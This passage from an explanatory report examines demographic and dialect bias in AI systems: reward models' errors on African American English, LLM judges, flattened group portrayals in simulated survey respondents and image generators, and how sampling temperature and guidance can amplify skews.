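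On average, the reward models best matched people in the American South with less formal education. This is surprising, since critics more often accuse chatbots of sharing educated liberals' views. The groups ranked in a fairly similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People with strong political views were among the worst matched, so the measure may favour groups whose answers are more evenly spread. A reward model with weak or erratic preferences would also spread its scores evenly, so the result doesn't show that the raters were mostly Southerners.

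The reward models varied more in how they handled stereotypes. One of them, UltraRM, tended to give its highest scores to stereotyped sentences about every group tested, while several others showed no clear preference. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group usually made its scores match that group's opinions less well.

Reward models also make more mistakes with African American English (AAE). *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study translated the prompts and answers into AAE using rules for grammar and pronunciation, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. The average error rate rose from about 22% to 26%.

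Some of these errors involved safety. One reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it did the reverse when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Training with this reward model could teach a language model to protect private information less reliably when a request is in AAE.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores the same answer received in each dialect. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. That would push a language model to reply to AAE in mainstream English. Some AAE speakers prefer such replies, so this effect is less clearly harmful than the loss of accuracy.

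The evidence that reward models give AAE itself lower scores is weaker, because the translations may have been awkward. Linguistics students who speak AAE had rated text from one of the translation tools at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE, and two favoured neither. This test also has a problem, because most of the texts were tweets and the researchers had to score them without a prompt. A better test would use prompts and answers written by AAE speakers.

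### Language models as judges

Language models are much cheaper than human raters, and developers now use them as automated judges to produce preference data and to test finished models. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several known faults of these judges. They tend to favour longer answers, answers from related models, and whichever answer comes first. They are also less reliable in languages with little training data.

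A judge that compares two answers may be more biased than one that scores each answer separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 2,019 pairs of AAE and standard English tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. AAE tweets got worse ratings than standard English ones even when the models saw each tweet separately. The gap grew when the models saw both tweets together, and in some cases it grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

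This is a concern for post-training because much preference data consists of choices between two answers. However, Kondapally and colleagues asked about stereotyped traits, not which text was the better answer, so their result suggests a risk for preference data but doesn't show how large it is.

The direction of bias between languages is less predictable. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges give higher scores to answers in languages they know poorly. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2 mostly scored teaching material in ten African languages lower than native speakers did. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a judge could score Yoruba higher than English and still score it lower than a Yoruba speaker would.

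If an LLM judge is too generous in one language, a developer may think their model works well in that language and stop improving it there. If the judge is too harsh, training may discourage answers that native speakers like. Judges can also be inconsistent, which makes a simple correction difficult. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that LLM judges gave different verdicts on the same content in different languages, and did worst in languages with little data.

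### Why less open prejudice doesn't settle the matter

Defenders of post-training can point out that human ratings made models much less openly prejudiced. Automated judges can also help. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on 11 types of bias and found that the best ones generally scored biased answers lower than clean ones. If developers stopped using ratings because the raters are unrepresentative, users would see more abuse, and minorities would probably suffer most.

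This defence holds for open prejudice, as the preference formula shows. If 95% of raters in both groups prefer an answer without a racial slur to one with a slur, the answer without it wins 95% of comparisons whatever the mix of raters. The mix matters only where groups disagree, as they did about the religious reply. Changing the mix also can't correct a prejudice that all the groups share, such as a low opinion of people who write in dialect.

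In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings. So nearly any group of raters would have made these models much less toxic, but the choice of raters still affected the result. Associations that raters don't notice, like those that word-pairing tests still detect, can persist whichever raters are chosen.

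### Learning from several groups

The simplest change is to stop discarding disagreement among raters. Developers often combine several ratings of an answer into one by majority vote, which makes a 2–1 split look unanimous. Ali and colleagues compared majority voting with other ways of using the same ratings.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
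| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating per answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating also gives a model more examples to learn from, but this can't be the main reason it worked well, since averaging did almost as well with one rating per answer. The poor result for unanimous answers is less informative because that method threw out most of the data. None of these methods gives a small group more influence: even with every rating kept, the secular reply in the earlier example still wins 63% of comparisons.

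A developer can instead give priority to ratings from the people a text is about. Suvarna and colleagues trained toxicity detectors only on group members' ratings, and their Llama-based detector beat the best existing system by 5.5% in matching members' judgements. Some improvement was to be expected because the training and test labels came from the same kind of raters, but the result still shows that a model can learn these judgements when it has the data.

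Better raters can't help if they never see an answer they like. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies to everyday requests. The replies expressed different values, such as tradition or individual freedom, and people's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then collected replies from 21 language models. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

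Developers usually collect preference data by sampling a few replies from a model and asking raters to choose between them. When the researchers sampled four replies at a time, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods could then learn preferences that they had failed to learn from ordinary samples. Four varied replies from one model worked better than samples from all 21 models. The researchers used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries and made them public.

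A developer that knows what each group prefers still has to decide how to use that information. The table applies four possible rules to the request about a loss, assuming users have the same mix of groups and preferences as the raters.

| Rule | Group A gets its preferred reply | Group B gets its preferred reply | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one average score, so always give the secular reply | 70% | 0% | 63% |
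| Make the worse-off group as satisfied as possible, by giving each reply half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each group the reply that most of its members prefer | 70% | 100% | 73% |
| Let each user choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Protecting the worse-off group lowers overall satisfaction from 63% to 50%, and preference data can't show whether that loss is justified. Tailoring replies to each group does better both overall and for the worse-off group, but it requires knowing or inferring which group a user belongs to, and 30% of group A still get the wrong reply. Letting users choose removes the need to infer their group. This suits questions of taste and belief, but not requests for someone else's PIN, which the model should refuse whatever the user prefers.

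## How group labels flatten the people they describe

A reply tailored to a group fails the members who want something different. A similar error can occur when the cue is a group label that the user chose to put in the prompt, rather than dialect. An illustrator might ask an image generator for "an Indian person", or an advertiser might ask a language model how "a 70-year-old woman" would react to a slogan. More than a billion people fit the first label. If the model keeps producing much the same person, it flattens the group by portraying it as more uniform than it is.

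Giving every member of a group its most common trait flattens the group. So does giving them whatever trait most distinguishes the group from other people, even if few members have it. The way people write captions encourages this second kind of flattening. Suppose 10% of the photographs of people in some country show traditional dress, and captions name the country for half of those photographs but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 photographs, the captions would name the country for 50 that show traditional dress and 45 that don't. A model that learned the country's name from these captions would associate it with traditional dress 53% of the time, over five times the 10% of all the photographs that show it.

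### How a small difference becomes a total one

Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B agree with a statement. Two people from the same group give the same answer 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 49.5% for two people from different groups. But if a model gives each group's most likely answer, it portrays everyone in A as agreeing and everyone in B as disagreeing.

If 55% of group A agrees with a statement, answering "agree" for every member is right 55% of the time, and no other rule that uses only the group label is more accurate about individuals. A model that answered "agree" for a random 55% of members would reproduce the group's mix of opinions but be right about individuals only 50.5% of the time. A developer who chooses models by their accuracy about individuals may therefore choose one that hides the disagreement within groups.

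Statisticians separate the variation between groups from the variation within them. If $w_g$ is a group's share of the people, $\mu_g$ its average answer, $\sigma_g^2$ the variance of its answers and $\mu$ the overall average, then

$$\text{total variation} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g - \mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g \sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The share of the total that lies between groups is called eta-squared, or $\eta^2$. With "agree" coded as 1, "disagree" as 0, and groups of equal size, the example gives these figures:

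| | Real people | Model that gives the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between groups | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Variation within groups | 0.2475 | 0 |
| Share between groups ($\eta^2$) | 1% | 100% |

In both columns, half of all people agree with the statement, so someone who checked only the overall result would find nothing wrong.

### Descriptions by outsiders and by members

Researchers began adding group labels to prompts partly because models' default answers suit some groups better than others. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which people aged 65 or over were among the groups whose opinions the default answers matched least. Describing a group in the prompt improved the match only modestly, though the 2026 paper notes that this part of the study left out age groups.

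Labels also produced stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a review, describes 2023 research in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu and its descriptions of Latina women used words such as "passionate" and "vibrant". *CoMPosT* (2023) defined a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates the features that make a group recognisable. Its method, which *Shachi* (2025) summarises, gives two scores. The first measures whether a simulated person's answers differ from a default person's, which can be reasonable. The second measures how far the answers exaggerate features associated with the group. Neither score compares the answers with what members of the group would write.

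*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, generation, and disability. The questions included what it is like to be a woman in American society and what people think about immigration. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers told the models to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity, and collected 100 answers per question.

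The study used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. The table gives the number of comparisons, across all four models, in which the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

| Identity in the prompt | Questions about life in the group | Questions about politics |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
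| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The models' answers to the political questions also resembled those of outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. The identity made little difference when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is that web text rarely includes information about who wrote it. A page that mentions "a blind person" may well have been written by a sighted person, and white people seldom mention that they are white. The model therefore learns what a label means largely from people outside the group. When prompted to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 generated an answer about not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border, which a blind person would have little reason to mention when giving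 an opinion on immigration.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. Participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', which could have affected that result. But the models' answers were still less varied when compared by wording and meaning. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, while one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

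Replacing a label such as "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the generated answers closer to those of group members, though using names helped less for white people. Using a sampling setting to make GPT-4's word choices more random produced nonsense before the answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Some users only want varied ideas, for example about how a new app might cause harm, and don't need the model to imitate a group. Wang and colleagues found that personas with random details, such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, usually worked at least as well for this purpose as personas based on race or gender. Random personas also avoid answers like those GPT-4 gave when prompted to respond as a Black woman, which included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis".

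### Newer models as survey respondents

Companies and researchers now survey simulated respondents in place of people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They gave each model a real respondent's demographic profile and asked how that person would answer.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the real figure was about 10% and the models' was 60% to 69%. These are extreme cases. Across the American questions, the models' figure exceeded the real one by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt, and larger models did no better.

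Chen and colleagues call this the opposite of flattening, because they use that word for blurring the differences between groups. But making each group look uniform can exaggerate how much the groups differ, as it did in the example of the 55% and 45%.

Choosing the most likely answer only partly explains the exaggeration. When the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead, the overall results came much closer to the real surveys, but the two Claude models exaggerated group differences in the American survey slightly more than before. This suggests that the models also overestimate how much the groups differ.

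An organisation that relied on these answers could make poor decisions. Sonnet 4.6 typically more than doubled the gaps between groups, and it misidentified the most extreme group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. When the question was whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while the model's differed by 74.

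The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found similar problems when it tested "digital twins", simulations of particular people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

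### The case for simulated respondents

The main argument for simulating survey respondents is cost. One company charges tens of thousands of dollars to give 1,000 people a ten-minute survey, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. A charity that can't afford this may have to choose between simulated answers and none. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation can be reasonable in such cases, in pilot studies, and in research that would expose people to distressing material.

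A table of how similar people answered in the past is even cheaper and can be more accurate. In the study by Chen and colleagues, no model predicted individuals' answers better than such a table, and on the international questions the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. But a table can't predict answers to questions nobody has asked before, which are the ones researchers most need to pilot.

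In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this use by simulating 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area with GPT-4.1. They based each simulation on the person's profile and answers to 258 questions in 2025, then had the model answer 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey. They registered their predictions before the survey began, so the model couldn't have seen the real answers in training.

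The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with only about 0.2 for two simpler statistical methods that used the 2025 answers. The simulation was even better at ranking the questions by how city and county residents would differ (0.88), but poor at predicting which questions would get varied answers (0.31). Its answers varied less than real people's, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. It also predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when 37.5% had. Such a simulation could help a researcher choose which questions to ask, but the researcher would still need to ask real people.

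Even an accurate simulation of a group would leave its members out of decisions that affect them. The Pew Research Center says a core purpose of polling is to ask real people for their views. Wang and colleagues note that outsiders have long spoken for disabled people, and that some researchers have used blindfolded volunteers instead of blind people.

### When more detail restores variation

A profile such as "woman, 70, Hispanic, Democrat" fits many people, and a model given only this profile cannot tell them apart. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) makes this point about predicting people's diets, which also depend on factors the profile leaves out, such as cooking skills. The obvious remedy is to give the model more information about each person.

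*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. A model then predicted answers that the researchers had withheld from it. The researchers have since rerun the test with Claude Opus 5.5.

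| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (same person two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Given only demographics, the model was about as accurate as guessing the most common answer for everyone, which was right 59.3% of the time. Its answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person more often than they matched the person's own. Given interviews and surveys, the model matched the person's own answers more often than the simulation's, and the gap between it and real people shrank by roughly half on most measures of distortion.

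A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves didn't improve accuracy. Yet removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the model had no survey answers. The results also depend on the model. GPT-4o, an older one, showed little loss of spread even when given only demographics.

Two other studies found smaller benefits from extra detail. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), rich personal data gave an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for demographics alone, and the answers still varied too little. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that longer descriptions helped some models estimate differences between political parties but made others worse at it. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), by contrast, simulations that used people's survey answers about retirement varied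 more than those that used demographics, on all four scales tested.

These results may differ because detail helps only when it bears on the question. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. They didn't help predict how people would act in games with real money, perhaps because people's accounts of their lives reveal little about that.

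The method that restored the most variation without further training required researchers to find and question real people first, at $60 each, which limits how much money simulation can save. The expense makes sense if they will reuse the simulations for many related questions. Five of the study's authors have founded or own shares in companies that simulate people, although the data collection came before those companies.

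Some developers give the model invented life stories instead. *Anamnesis* (2026) has a language model write the stories, then selects a set whose demographics match the target population. This is cheaper, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that simulations based on such stories still get the correlations between people's answers wrong.

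### National labels in images

Image generators visibly flatten nationalities. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, such as cooking, jogging and working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 images overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia.

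Some of the traditional clothing may be accurate, since many people wear it every day, but the study had no figures for how many. The sports pictures are clearer evidence of a problem, because in 15.9% of the pictures of football and jogging, someone wore clothes unsuited to the activity. Gemini, the newer model, produced such pictures more often than DALL-E 3 (18.2% against 13.6%).

Some of the stereotypes come from software that rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. When Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, OpenAI's software added traditional Saudi attire to the prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) gave the same image models both the original and the rewritten prompts. Kangaroos for Australia and pubs for the UK were typical only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the image models added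 bindis and curry even without rewriting, so turning off rewriting would not remove all the stereotypes.

Automatic scoring could make the problem worse. Alsudais found that CLIP and two other models rated pictures with traditional clothing as a better match for prompts that named a country. Developers use CLIP to filter training pictures, so it could also favour such pictures during filtering, though the study didn't test this.

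People disagree about how harmful these pictures are. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants found stereotypes in every picture of their country but considered none demeaning, because the pictures matched the image Switzerland promotes to tourists. Ugandan participants considered 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning and feared they could harm tourism.

A label in a prompt can also change too little of the image. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* reports that when prompts asked Stable Diffusion for people of a particular ethnicity, the model often changed only their skin tone and kept the same cultural setting.

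### Categories chosen in advance

Developers and auditors often choose which groups to count before they train or test anything. *Ethical-Lens*, for example, evaluates bias in images using two genders, five races and six age bands. An evaluation like this can't detect that a model never draws non-binary people, and it has no category for someone with parents of different races. Its single "Asian" category would also hide a shortage of Indian faces, such as the one Gupta and Brown found.

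Separate counts for each trait also miss people who belong to several groups. Suppose a model draws 100 managers, of whom 50 are white women and 50 are Black men. It passes a test of gender balance and a test of racial balance, but it has drawn no Black women. Similarly, averaging errors separately by gender and by skin tone would have understated the errors that *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women.

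Counting combinations of labels avoids this flattening but needs far more data. Two genders, five races and six age bands make 60 combinations, so 600 pictures would average only ten per combination. Adding disability or religion would multiply the number of combinations again. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to use broad categories, even when they know that differences within each group are lost.

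The categories are also harder to apply than the totals suggest. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, raters disagreed about ethnicity in 14.7% of 1,200 generated pictures, but about gender in only one picture. They may have agreed on gender because the generators draw few people whose gender is unclear. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, a study of generated pictures of anaesthesiologists, agreement about race ranged from 0.13, little better than chance, to 0.87. Generated people have no actual ethnicity to check against, so when raters disagree, no one can show which of them is right.

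## When outputs are more skewed than the training data

If 80% of the surgeons in a model's training pictures are men, a model that matched those proportions would draw surgeons as men about 80% of the time. Some models draw men more often than that, which is called bias amplification. Skewed data alone can't explain the increase.

Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification by how far each set of pictures is from an equal split. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for an occupation and $D$ is the percentage in the training data, amplification is

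$$A = |G - 50| - |D - 50|$$

Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in the data and 10% of those the model draws. The generated pictures are 40 percentage points from an equal split and the data is 25 points away, so the amplification is 15 points. A negative result would mean the model had reduced the skew.

The formula doesn't detect reversals. If the share of women rose from 30% in the training data to 70% in the output, $A$ would be zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations that were mostly one sex in the data and mostly the other in the output.

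A comparison with labour statistics can't show that a model amplifies the bias in its training data, because it tests the data and the model together. Suppose 30% of a country's engineers are women, but only 10% of the engineers in both the training pictures and the generated ones. The model has matched its data exactly, and the exaggeration came from the people who took, chose and posted the pictures. The comparison would still make the model look responsible. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to a well-known 2023 study of Stable Diffusion by Bianchi and colleagues, which used real-world statistics. Developers need to separate the two effects to know whether to change the data or the model.

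A strong correlation between data and outputs, such as the one behind Girrbach and colleagues' figure of 60% to 70%, can't show amplification either.

### How temperature sharpens a skew

Some amplification can arise after training, during sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts a language model's probabilities for the next token before the software draws one. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the adjusted probability is

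$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 squares each probability, and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model has learned that 80% of surgeons are men, the squares are 0.64 for men and 0.04 for women, so men's share rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software becomes almost certain to choose the most likely option.

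| Men's share in the model's probabilities | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

In the last column, the model always chooses the most likely option. A divided group looks unanimous for the same reason when a model gives every member the most likely answer. Some software also discards unlikely options before choosing. It might keep only the most likely options whose probabilities together reach 90%. If "he" has a probability of 95%, it is the only option kept, so the software never chooses "she".

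The calculation assumes that a single choice settles the character's sex. In a real story, a name or a job title may settle it several sentences before the first pronoun, which makes the effect of temperature harder to predict. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six language models write short stories about animals at two or three temperatures each, mostly between 0.75 and 1.25. For an option with a probability of 80%, the formula predicts a share of 86% at 0.75 and 75% at 1.25, but the mix of male, female and neutral characters in the stories hardly changed. In many of the stories, one option may have had a probability close to 100%, in which case changing the temperature would have little effect.

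### Guidance in image generators

Guidance, the technique that makes pictures match a prompt more closely, can sharpen a skew in a similar way. An image model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the model estimates how to change the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{s}(x, y) = s(x, y) + w\,[\,s(x, y) - s(x)\,]$$

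Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $y$ is the prompt, $s$ is the estimated direction of change and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. With $w = 0$, the model simply follows the prompt. Each direction is the slope of a log probability, so adding directions corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid y) \propto p(x \mid y) \left( \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)} \right)^{w}$$

Suppose pictures differ only in the person's sex, and men appear in 80% of the pictures of surgeons and 50% of all pictures. With $w = 1$, men get a weight of 0.8 × (0.8/0.5) = 1.28 and women get 0.2 × (0.2/0.5) = 0.08. Men's share is then 1.28/1.36, or 94%, the same as when the temperature was halved for text. With $w = 3$, it is 99.6%.

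Guidance can also create a skew where the data for an occupation has none. If an occupation's pictures are evenly split between men and women but 60% of all pictures show men, the same formula with $w = 1$ gives 60% women. This is because guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the occupation's pictures from pictures in general, which in this case is a higher share of women.

In practice, guidance only approximates these results, because the software applies the first formula to noisy pictures at every step, and sharpening the noisy versions isn't equivalent to sharpening the finished ones. Taking a limited number of steps adds more errors.

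Roos and colleagues tested the effect of such settings by training small models on deliberately skewed sets of pictures, then changing only how the models generated new ones. Some pictures were handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit. Others were faces, in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same trained model generated pictures that were less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed than the data with strong guidance. In several tests, taking more steps had a similar effect to strengthening the guidance.

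Roos and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of steps, a setting most users never think about, the share of women fell by about three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The pictures stopped getting better well before the share of women stopped falling. They did not measure the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so the experiment doesn't establish amplification.

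Roos and colleagues suggest that a process with few steps makes large errors early, and that these errors push some pictures towards rarer results. Some methods also add fresh noise partway through. In the digit tests, this noise affected the skew only during a middle part of the process, probably when the model was determining the background colour. The noise can move a picture from one course to another, and most courses lead to the common kind of picture.

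If a trained model can reduce a skew at some settings and amplify it at others, no single figure describes how much it amplifies. Roos and colleagues argue that the output after a very large number of steps is closest to what the model learned. Users, however, see the output at the settings the service has chosen.

### What remains after a fair comparison

Removing prompts and guidance is one way to isolate the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues did this with image models trained on pictures of celebrities and clothes that were already labeled for dozens of traits, then compared 10,000 generated pictures with real ones. For traits that are clearly present or absent, the average difference in frequency was as low as 0.71 percentage points for celebrities and 0.98 for clothes. For traits that come in degrees, it was at least 3.25 points for celebrities and 4.73 for clothes.

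These averages count increases and decreases alike, so they include traits that became less common. Part of the larger difference comes from the software that labelled the pictures. If many faces are close to the line between two labels, a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it. A smaller model and a generative adversarial network, which is an older type of model, changed the frequencies more. But for the main models, training alone changed the balance of clear-cut traits very little.

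Models that follow prompts are harder to assess, because researchers must decide which training pictures to compare with the output. Seshadri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw people in 62 occupations, using four prompts and generating 500 pictures for each pairing of occupation and prompt. They first compared the results with all the training pictures whose captions named the occupation, then with pictures whose captions were more like the prompts.

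| Captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

The first restriction helps because people mention sex more often when it is unexpected, as with female mechanics. In the engineer example, women were 40% of the engineers in captions that mentioned sex but 10% in those that didn't. The prompts didn't mention sex, so the fair comparison is with the 10%, which was also the share of women in the model's images. The second restriction deals with other mismatches. Many captions containing "president" refer to the president of a company or a local association, while a short prompt for "a president" tends to produce a national leader, often an American one.

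Finally, the researchers used the captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the amplification, because when a caption states the person's sex, the model nearly always draws it correctly and so can't amplify the imbalance. For captions that don't state it, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

Some of the amplification has no explanation yet. With both restrictions in place, amplification was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Wording can also reverse the skew. A "portrait photo" of an attorney usually showed a man, while images of an attorney "at work" more often showed a woman. The result of an audit that used only one of these prompts would therefore depend on which one it used.

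The matched comparison shows that most of the extra skew comes from how people write captions, not from a tendency of the model to exaggerate. But matching the captions does not change what users see. Someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, which is a good reason to keep reporting the unmatched figure as well.

### The claim that models amplify human bias

Two studies cited as evidence of amplification do not isolate what a model did to its training data, although commentators often describe amplification as a settled fact. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) include both studies among their evidence that models exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who produced it, and that many biases get worse with each generation of models. The study by Bianchi and colleagues has the baseline problem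 described above, and the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues compared models' stereotypes with those that people had expressed in surveys.

Their claim about successive generations of models is also too general. The share of men rose and then fell across four versions of Stable Diffusion, and the skew in stories about people at work has reversed since GPT-2 XL.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues have a stronger argument that clean data wouldn't be enough. They cite research in which language models preferred text written by language models to text written by people. In other research they cite, models repeatedly chose between equally good candidates from invented groups and came to favour some groups over others. Old prejudices in the data are unlikely to explain that preference, because the groups didn't exist before the experiment.

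In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), Plečko compared ten open language models with three American surveys, on drug use, health and income, and found that the models did not consistently overstate or understate the gaps between groups. The method divides each gap into three parts. For marijuana use, one part works through education and income, another reflects differences in age and sex, and the third is what remains when all of these are equal. To measure a model's gaps, Plečko gave it some facts about a person, had it write a short story that supplied the other facts, and used another model to extract the answers.

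Each model was tested on 27 effects in all. Among those that put a group at a disadvantage in the real surveys, the models changed the effects as follows:

| Change in the effect | Lowest share for any model | Highest share for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 15% | 44% |
| Weakened | 30% | 59% |
| Reversed | 7% | 44% |

In eight of the ten models, weakening was at least as common as amplification. The study also counts any increase, however small, as amplification. Random error would make a perfect copy of the survey look amplified about half the time, so shares of 15% to 44% don't indicate a general tendency to amplify. The baseline is the American population rather than the training data, so the increases may have come from the training data.

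Reversing a disparity can do as much harm as amplifying it. In the drug survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana every month than white respondents with the same age, sex, education and income. In the stories where Gemma 3 27B supplied education and income as well as drug use, Black and Hispanic characters were 4.3 points more likely to do so. In the health survey, minority respondents were 5.7 points more likely to have diabetes than comparable white respondents, but in Qwen 3.5 27B's stories, minority characters were 1.8 points less likely to have it. A health service that relied on Qwen could overlook patients at risk.

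### Animal characters in children's stories

Whether a skew has grown can also depend on how researchers treat characters with no stated sex. Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They used seven animals and four destinations, collected 23,800 stories, and recorded the pronouns for the main animal. The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2%. In the rest, the models wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear.

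The models' stories can be compared with two sets of human writing, both from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025). Walsh and a team of data journalists recorded the sex of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. They also asked about 1,300 people to continue almost the same story, always with the river as the destination, so the table uses only the models' river stories.

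| | Male | Female | Neutral or not stated | Female share of animals with a stated sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 32% |
| Stories by people | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Stories by models | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 8% |

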